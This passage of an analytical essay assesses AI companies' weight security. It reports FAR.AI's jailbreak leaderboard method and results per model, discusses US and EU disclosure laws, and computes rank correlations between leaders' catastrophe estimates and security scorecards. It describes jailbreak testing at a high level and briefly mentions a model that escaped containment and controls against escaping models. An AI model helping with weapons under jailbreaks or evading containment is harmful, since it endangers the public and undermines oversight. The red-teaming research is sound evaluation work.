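A confirmed theft would be much stronger evidence than any policy, because it would show that a company's defences had failed at least once. The absence of reported thefts is much weaker evidence of good security, because a company may not notice that a file has been copied when the original is still in place, and may not tell anyone if it does notice.

A year without a reported theft barely helps to distinguish a company with strong security from one with weak security. Suppose a company with weak security has a 50 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, a company with strong security has a 10 per cent chance, and one theft in five becomes public. The weak company then has a 90 per cent chance of getting through the year without a reported theft, and the strong company has a 98 per cent chance.

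Comparing companies by the number of incidents they report could be misleading. A company with good monitoring notices more intrusions, and an honest company reports more of them. Companies with the most valuable models probably also attract the most attacks.

Governments also have difficulty detecting breaches. Brundage mentions reports that hackers have penetrated American critical infrastructure so thoroughly that it will take years just to understand the damage.

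Some incidents also concern failures other than poor weight security. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, shows that OpenAI had failed to contain one of its models, but not whether an outsider could have stolen the model's weights.

### Testing how easily people can misuse a model

Researchers can test models directly instead of relying on companies' statements, as FAR.AI, a research non-profit, did in the summer of 2026. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measured how hard it is to make a model help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or with cyberattacks. The researchers sent requests to the companies' servers, as a paying customer would.

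The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from public sources. They combined these at random into 1,000 jailbreaks, and an experienced tester put together another 500. The test set had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas (radiological and nuclear weapons counted as one). Running every jailbreak on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers started with eight requests per area and dropped jailbreaks that worked on fewer than half. They tried the rest on 24 requests per area, then tried those that worked on at least half of the 24 on all 72. FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the requests in an area.

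The table shows the results for the four companies' newest models. FAR.AI tested Gemini in the week of 29 June and the other three in the week of 13 July.

| Model | Company | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among the expert's 500 | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
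| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |

About one in 16 random jailbreaks was universal against Grok 4.5, and about one in 56 was universal against Gemini 3.1 Pro. More than three-quarters of the expert's jailbreaks were universal against Grok, and nearly half were universal against Gemini.

Claude and GPT could still be vulnerable despite the two zeros. Even if one random jailbreak in 300 worked on them, a sample of 1,000 could by chance include none that worked. The $14,000 is therefore an estimate of the least an attacker would probably have to spend. The costs are also estimates for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices.

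FAR.AI left out more powerful attacks that adapt to a model's answers, and it did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. It described its results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Its automatic graders also missed nearly a quarter of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people checked, so the true counts may be higher. The gap between the companies is so large that these limitations probably don't change their order much. Anthropic's and OpenAI's previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had no universal jailbreaks either.

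These results measure jailbreak resistance better than any scorecard measures weight security, but they don't show how well a company protects its weights from theft. A jailbreak gets a model to misbehave while its weights stay on the company's servers, whereas someone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards altogether. Claude Fable 5's weights could therefore be easy to steal even if the model resisted every jailbreak in the test.

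Google may have the opposite combination. Its model did badly in the test, but in 2024 Stein-Perlman and another commentator both had the impression that Google protected its information better than Anthropic and OpenAI did. If they were right and this has not changed, ranking companies by resistance to jailbreaks would put Google below two companies whose weights are easier to steal.

Good safeguards can make weight security more important. A criminal who can get Grok 4.5 to help with a cyberattack for a few dollars has little reason to steal its weights for that purpose. If Claude refuses to help, the criminal has more reason to steal its weights.

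Nobody can build a similar leaderboard for weight security without the companies' help. Anyone can pay to use a model and see whether it refuses a request, but testing whether outsiders can steal its weights means breaking into the company's network, which is a crime without permission. A company that gives permission can usually decide how much of the result to publish. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for testers and auditors who act in good faith, and rules that stop companies from choosing auditors who are likely to favour them.

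### What the law adds

New laws in Europe and the United States require companies to disclose more than they did when researchers compiled most of the scorecards, but most of the details still go to officials rather than the public.

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives companies one way to comply with them. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the Code requires companies to specify which attackers they intend their security to stop.

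The Code also requires companies to keep a register of every device and location where they store unreleased weights, prevent unauthorised copying, and allow only necessary staff into data centres, with regular inspections. A regulator with this information could check much more thoroughly than Habryka could whether a cloud company's staff could reach Anthropic's weights.

The EU's rules applied to new models from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies can comply by following the Code or in some other way. Those that follow the Code give their full safety framework to the EU's AI Office, while the public gets a summary at most. A company may therefore tell regulators which attackers it can stop without telling anyone else.

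California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety and security protocols. The bill's sponsor explains on a California State Senate page that developers may redact these protocols to protect intellectual property. Companies must also report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

The definition of such an incident leaves a large gap. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If thieves copied a company's weights but nobody had been hurt, the company would not have to report the theft. It would have to report it if somebody used the stolen model in a fatal attack a year later, but that would be too late to prevent the attack.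 Even then, the public would probably not learn the company's name from the state, because the yearly summaries the office is due to publish from 2027 will be anonymous.

New York's RAISE Act gives companies less time to report to officials. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* described a 72-hour deadline in the 2025 version of the bill. New York later amended the act, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats it and the California and Illinois laws as versions of the same template. A shorter deadline helps officials respond, but it helps the public judge a company's security only if officials share the information.

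The Illinois law, signed in July 2026, comes closest to dealing with the problem of proof. Starting in 2028, it requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent rule. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says that large developers must also publish and follow a framework from 2028, which includes how they protect unreleased weights.

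An auditor could then find out whether a company like Birch has more than a part-time employee working on its insider-risk programme. But the auditor checks whether the company complies with the law, which lets each company write its own framework. A company that promises only "appropriate" protection for its weights could pass every year with security that would not stop a competent criminal.

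## Whether higher estimates go with better scores

Only two of the five chief executives, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, have given a numerical estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and both estimates are high. Amodei's company ranked first of the five in the Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's Index, and Musk's ranked last.

The table adds the other three companies and scorecards. SaferAI's score is for containment, the part of its ratings that covers theft. The Index has no separate score for weight security, so its column shows how well a company does on safety in general. Its reviewers give each company letter grades in several areas, and the Future of Life Institute converts these to numbers, with 4.3 for an A+, and averages them.

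| Company | Leader's stated estimate | AI Lab Watch, security (July 2025) | White House study, weight security (end of 2024) | SaferAI, containment (2025) | Index, overall (Summer 2026, maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 3% | 67% | 40% | 2.66 |
| xAI | 10–20% | 0% | Did not sign | 0% | 0.65 |
| OpenAI | No number; signed the 2023 statement | 0% | 67% | 40% | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | No number; signed the 2023 statement | 5% | 33% | 25% | 2.01 |
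| Meta | Existential risk is theoretical and long-term | 0% | 0% | 10% | 1.32 |

Anthropic is first or joint first on three scorecards and second on AI Lab Watch. xAI is last or joint last on all three scorecards that cover it. Meta, whose leader is the least worried, is near the bottom throughout, as would be expected if worry about catastrophe led companies to protect their models better.

### Working out the rank correlation

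A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings of the same companies agree. It is 1 if the orderings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

The calculation for the 2026 Index uses two rankings of the five companies. The first is by their leaders' estimates, with 1 for the highest. OpenAI and Google DeepMind share third and fourth place, so each gets the average, 3.5. The second is by Index score. The average rank in both rankings is 3. The next step is to subtract 3 from each of a company's two ranks and multiply the results.

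| Company | Rank by estimate | Distance from 3 | Rank in Index | Distance from 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | −2 | 1 | −2 | 4 |
| xAI | 2 | −1 | 5 | 2 | −2 |
| OpenAI | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The products add up to 3.5. Dividing this by the square root of 9.5 × 10 puts it on a scale from −1 to 1. The 9.5 and 10 are the sums of the squared distances in the two rankings. The result is 3.5 ÷ 9.75, or 0.36.

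Anthropic and Meta raise the correlation because each ranks on the same side of the average on both lists. xAI lowers it because it ranks second on one list and last on the other.

### The results, and how easily luck could produce them

With so few companies, two unrelated rankings will often agree fairly well by chance. Five companies can be ranked in 120 orders. Only five of those orders have a correlation of 0.9 or more with a given ranking: the identical order and the four that swap one pair of neighbours. A correlation that high would therefore occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time. Eight orders have a correlation of 0.8 or more, which would occur by chance nearly 7 per cent of the time.

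Researchers often ask for a result that luck would produce less than 5 per cent of the time, which is a lenient standard, since one in twenty unrelated pairs of rankings would still pass. Five companies need a correlation of about 0.9 to meet it. (The tie between OpenAI and Google DeepMind lowers the bar slightly, to 0.87.)

The next table gives the correlation for each scorecard and how often randomly shuffling the scores among the companies would produce a correlation at least as high.

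| Scorecard | Correlation with leaders' estimates | Random shuffles that do at least as well | Correlation without xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch, security | 0.29 | 30% | 0.50 |
| White House study, weight security | 0.83 (four companies) | 17% | 0.83 |
| SaferAI, containment | 0.24 | 37% | 0.83 |
| Index, Winter 2025 | 0.67 | 13% | 0.95 |
| Index, Summer 2026 | 0.36 | 32% | 0.95 |

The Summer 2025 edition of the Index ranked the five companies in the same order as the winter edition, so its correlation is also 0.67.

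All the correlations are positive, but none passes the test. The White House study's correlation is high, at 0.83, but it leaves out xAI, the company that fits the pattern worst, because xAI never signed the commitments.

Without xAI, the correlation for the 2026 Index rises to 0.95, the highest value possible given the tie. Any order with Anthropic first and Meta last gives this value. Two of the 24 possible orders meet that condition, so it would occur by chance 8 per cent of the time. With only four companies and this tie, the correlation therefore cannot be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

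There is also no good reason to leave xAI out. Musk is one of only two leaders who have given a numerical estimate, so excluding his company discards half of the firmest evidence about what leaders believe. Removing xAI because it doesn't fit the theory would improve the fit even if the theory were false.

The results also depend on whose estimates are used and how they are ranked, and a reader could defend any of the rankings below. Amodei's and Musk's estimates overlap. If their companies tied for first place, the correlation for the 2026 Index would fall from 0.36 to 0.16, and if Musk ranked above Amodei, it would be −0.05. If Paul Christiano's estimate of about 50% put OpenAI first, the correlation would rise to 0.60.

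The result also depends on which security criterion is used. Besides containment measures, Stelling and colleagues scored how clearly each framework sets the level of security that a model needs once it reaches a danger threshold. Google DeepMind and Meta got 75 per cent, Anthropic 50, xAI 25 and OpenAI 10. The correlation between these scores and leaders' estimates is about −0.4, in the opposite direction to the result for containment measures, although the study scored both criteria from the same documents.

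### Experience in security

Google scores best on AI Lab Watch, by two percentage points, but trails Anthropic and OpenAI in the White House study and on SaferAI's containment criteria. If scores mostly reflected experience protecting valuable data, Google should lead on all three, because it has done this for far longer than either of the other companies has existed. The White House study and SaferAI's criteria instead give credit for specific written statements.

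Amazon and Microsoft are better evidence that experience matters. Both run large cloud businesses, and they have the two highest containment scores of SaferAI's twelve companies, at 74 and 49 per cent. Amazon's framework has nearly three pages on security and names the encryption standards the company uses. According to Stelling and colleagues, Amazon also checks some of its protections with formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about how a system behaves.

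Neither Microsoft nor Amazon has a leader known for warning about extinction. Microsoft's Satya Nadella told *WIRED* in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of artificial general intelligence. In December 2023, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI tools were much more likely to save people than to destroy them.

If Microsoft and Amazon share last place with Meta in the ranking by estimate, the correlation for SaferAI's containment scores falls from 0.24 to −0.41. In the White House study, where Microsoft scored 67 per cent and Amazon 33, it falls from 0.83 to 0.48. AI Lab Watch covers Microsoft but not Amazon, and its correlation rises from 0.29 to 0.44 because Microsoft scored zero. The placement of these two companies is even rougher than that of the original five, but these changes show how much the answer depends on which companies are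 compared.

Experience can't be the whole explanation either, since Google has it and scored only 25 per cent for containment. But Amazon and Microsoft show that a company can promise detailed protection for ordinary commercial reasons. Cloud customers expect to read about encryption and access controls before they hand over their data, and a company that already documents these can easily add a few pages about model weights.

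### A habit of publishing

A company that publishes a lot gives scorers more to credit. AI Lab Watch allows a rough test of this because it scored companies separately on two kinds of openness. Anthropic got 68 per cent for doing safety research, publishing it and helping outside researchers, while Google DeepMind got 56, OpenAI 37, Meta 28 and xAI zero. For sharing information about risks and incidents, Anthropic got 35 per cent, OpenAI 32, xAI 28, Google DeepMind 13 and Meta zero.

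The table shows how well each of these rankings agrees with the scorecards, compared with the ranking by leaders' estimates.

| Scorecard | Leaders' estimates | Safety research | Sharing information on risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch, security | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| White House study, weight security (four companies) | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| SaferAI, containment | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Index, Summer 2026 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

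The research score predicts a company's place better than its leader's estimate does on three of the four scorecards. The information score also predicts it better than the estimate on three.

Like the others, these figures cover only five companies, which is too few to rule out luck. Research may also be one way a leader's beliefs affect a company, because a worried leader has reason to fund it. But xAI scored zero for research despite Musk's estimate, so a leader's worry doesn't reliably lead to research.

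The Index shows more directly how openness affects scores. The Future of Life Institute sends companies a survey and counts a reply in their favour. xAI replied for the Winter 2025 edition but not for Summer 2026, while Meta did the reverse. Meta's score rose from 1.10 to 1.32 and xAI's fell from 1.17 to 0.65, so they swapped places among the five companies. The correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.36 only because of this swap.

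The survey explains at most part of the change. xAI's grade for information sharing fell from C to D, which accounts for roughly a third of its overall fall, and its grade for governance fell from D to F. But the two companies had been only 0.07 points apart in Winter 2025, so a small change was enough to reverse their order. The higher correlation in 2025 was therefore not much more reliable than the lower one in 2026.

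The White House study, which counts only what companies publish, gave OpenAI no point for detecting insider threats. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered an alleged spy in October 2026 and that the FBI has since arrested the person. The case could reflect poor vetting, because OpenAI gave the person access, or good detection, because it found out, and the missing point doesn't help decide which.

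### Meta's published weights

Meta's low scores may have little to do with Mark Zuckerberg's views on extinction, because the company had published the weights of its best-known models and so had no need to protect them from theft.

If Meta's scores are low for this reason, they are not evidence for the theory, and the comparison should leave Meta out. Without Meta, the correlation among the other four companies is −0.06 for AI Lab Watch's security score and 0.06 for SaferAI's containment score. The weak positive relationship in these two scores therefore comes from Meta's place at the bottom of both lists. For the 2026 Index, the correlation falls only from 0.36 to 0.32.

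The explanation has limits, since Meta's framework also covered unreleased models and still earned only 10 per cent for containment. It also may not apply to Meta's newer models. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) lists Muse Spark 1.1 as Meta's release of July 2026, after the evidence for all three security scores was complete. If Meta keeps that model's weights private, it has the same reason as its competitors to protect them, and the old scores are little evidence of whether it does.

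Openness affects the Index differently. In Winter 2025 the Future of Life Institute urged Meta to be more cautious about releasing model weights, so the Institute treats publication itself as a risk. A company that publishes dangerous weights can therefore deserve a low safety score even though those weights can no longer be stolen.

### The scorecards are not independent

Three of the four scorecards agree closely. The White House study and SaferAI's containment scores put Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in the same order, and the rank correlation between SaferAI's containment scores and the 2026 Index is 0.97. Such similar results would be strong evidence about the companies if they came from three separate investigations.

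But the investigations overlap. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's criteria and drew on its evidence to grade safety frameworks. To grade existential safety, it used AI Lab Watch's record of each company's research and added newer work. The Institute's reviewers gave their own grades and could have disagreed with SaferAI, but they started from much of the same material. This overlap also inflates the correlation of 0.90 between AI Lab Watch's research score and the Index.

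The White House study and SaferAI also share a source. Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic its point for insider threats because of the company's published security standard, which is part of the framework that Stelling and colleagues rated. One well-written document can therefore raise a company's score on several scorecards. If it overstates the company's security, all of those scores will be too high.

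One of the Index's 37 indicators is whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, so a leader can slightly raise the company's score just by giving a high estimate. This makes a positive correlation a little more likely even if the estimate has no effect on how the company behaves.

### Why a sincere belief might not lead to better security

Even if security were measured perfectly, higher estimates might not go with better scores, because a leader with a higher p(doom) may not expect the theft of a model to add more to the danger than other leaders do.

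Suppose the invented leaders A and B again put the chance of catastrophe at 20 and 2 per cent, and each could buy a programme that cuts the chance of theft by 20 percentage points. This time, A believes a theft would raise the risk by only a thousandth of its current level, because A thinks the real danger is what A's own systems will do. B still thinks a theft would raise the risk by a tenth. The programme is then worth 0.20 × 0.0002 × $1 trillion, or $40 million, to A. That is a tenth of the $400 million it is still worth to B, even though A's estimate of catastrophe is ten times as high.

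Leaders who mainly fear losing control of AI may reason this way. But some measures protect against both theft and loss of control. For example, a limit on how much data can leave a building hinders both a thief and an escaping model. Leaders with this fear should also do well at controlling their own models, which the Index grades under existential safety, a category that includes monitoring models inside the company. Anthropic and OpenAI got D+ there, Google DeepMind D, and Meta and xAI F. Fear of losing control is therefore a poor explanation for xAI's weak security scores, because it should have improved xAI's existential safety grade, and xAI did no better there.

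Other leaders may think the main danger is a careless competitor. If that competitor will build an equally powerful model within months anyway, stealing one adds little to the danger. A leader might also believe that the world is safer if the more careful company stays ahead, and so avoid any security measure that slows research. But a leader with this view has an equally good reason to spend more on security, since a theft would give the careful company's lead to the competitor it fears.

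The remaining possibility is that leaders want strong security but can't adopt it alone while their competitors don't. Fortune (2025) reports that Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, blames a lack of regulation for letting competition override safety precautions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Index's reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development at dangerous thresholds. These companies have very different leaders but changed course in the same way, which suggests that they face the same pressure.

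A leader who says that competition prevents better security should at least welcome rules that bind every company, because they would remove the disadvantage of acting alone. By that test, the excuse is more credible from Anthropic than from its closest competitors. In Winter 2025 the Future of Life Institute described Anthropic as relatively supportive of state and international rules on AI safety, but told OpenAI and Google DeepMind to lobby less against state rules. A company may have sound objections to a particular bill, but a leader who makes this excuse and opposes laws requiring better security of every competitor needs to explain which law would be acceptable.

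### Weak security as a sign of weak belief

A sceptic would say that people who truly expect a disaster prepare for it, so leaders who don't prepare don't expect one. The Future of Life Institute came close to this view in 2026. It found that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, leaders' reassuring messages did not match how the companies did business or which laws they supported, and it called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

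The sceptic's case is strongest against xAI, because xAI has neglected measures that take few resources. On security, xAI writes in its framework only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards", and Stelling and colleagues gave it no credit for this. It didn't answer the Institute's survey, and the Institute found no evidence that it has a meaningful safety team. Competition may explain why a company doesn't keep its weights in a sealed building, but not why one worth many billions of dollars doesn't describe its access controls. Either Musk's estimate has little influence on how he runs xAI, or he thinks nothing xAI does will change the outcome. His remark that he is "somewhat reconciled" to a bad result fits the second possibility at least as well as the first.

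The case against Anthropic is weaker. Its containment score is the joint highest of the five, and it is working on protections that its current policy does not require. But the sceptic can fairly ask why Anthropic dropped its commitment to protect its most dangerous models from states when its chief executive gives a 25 per cent chance of disaster. Anthropic argues that stopping alone would help less careful developers. This is coherent, but it would also suit a company that simply wanted to keep growing, and outsiders cannot tell from the decision which motive was behind it.

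A security score, even an accurate one, is also weak evidence of how worried a chief executive is about catastrophe. Companies protect their models to keep trade secrets, satisfy customers and obey the law, as well as to prevent catastrophe. They neglect security because they are rushed or inexperienced, as well as because their leaders doubt the risk. If the sceptic were right that poor security shows a leader is not worried, good security should show that a leader is. Amazon's containment score of 74 per cent would then suggest that its leaders are the most worried in the industry, but nothing they have said supports that.
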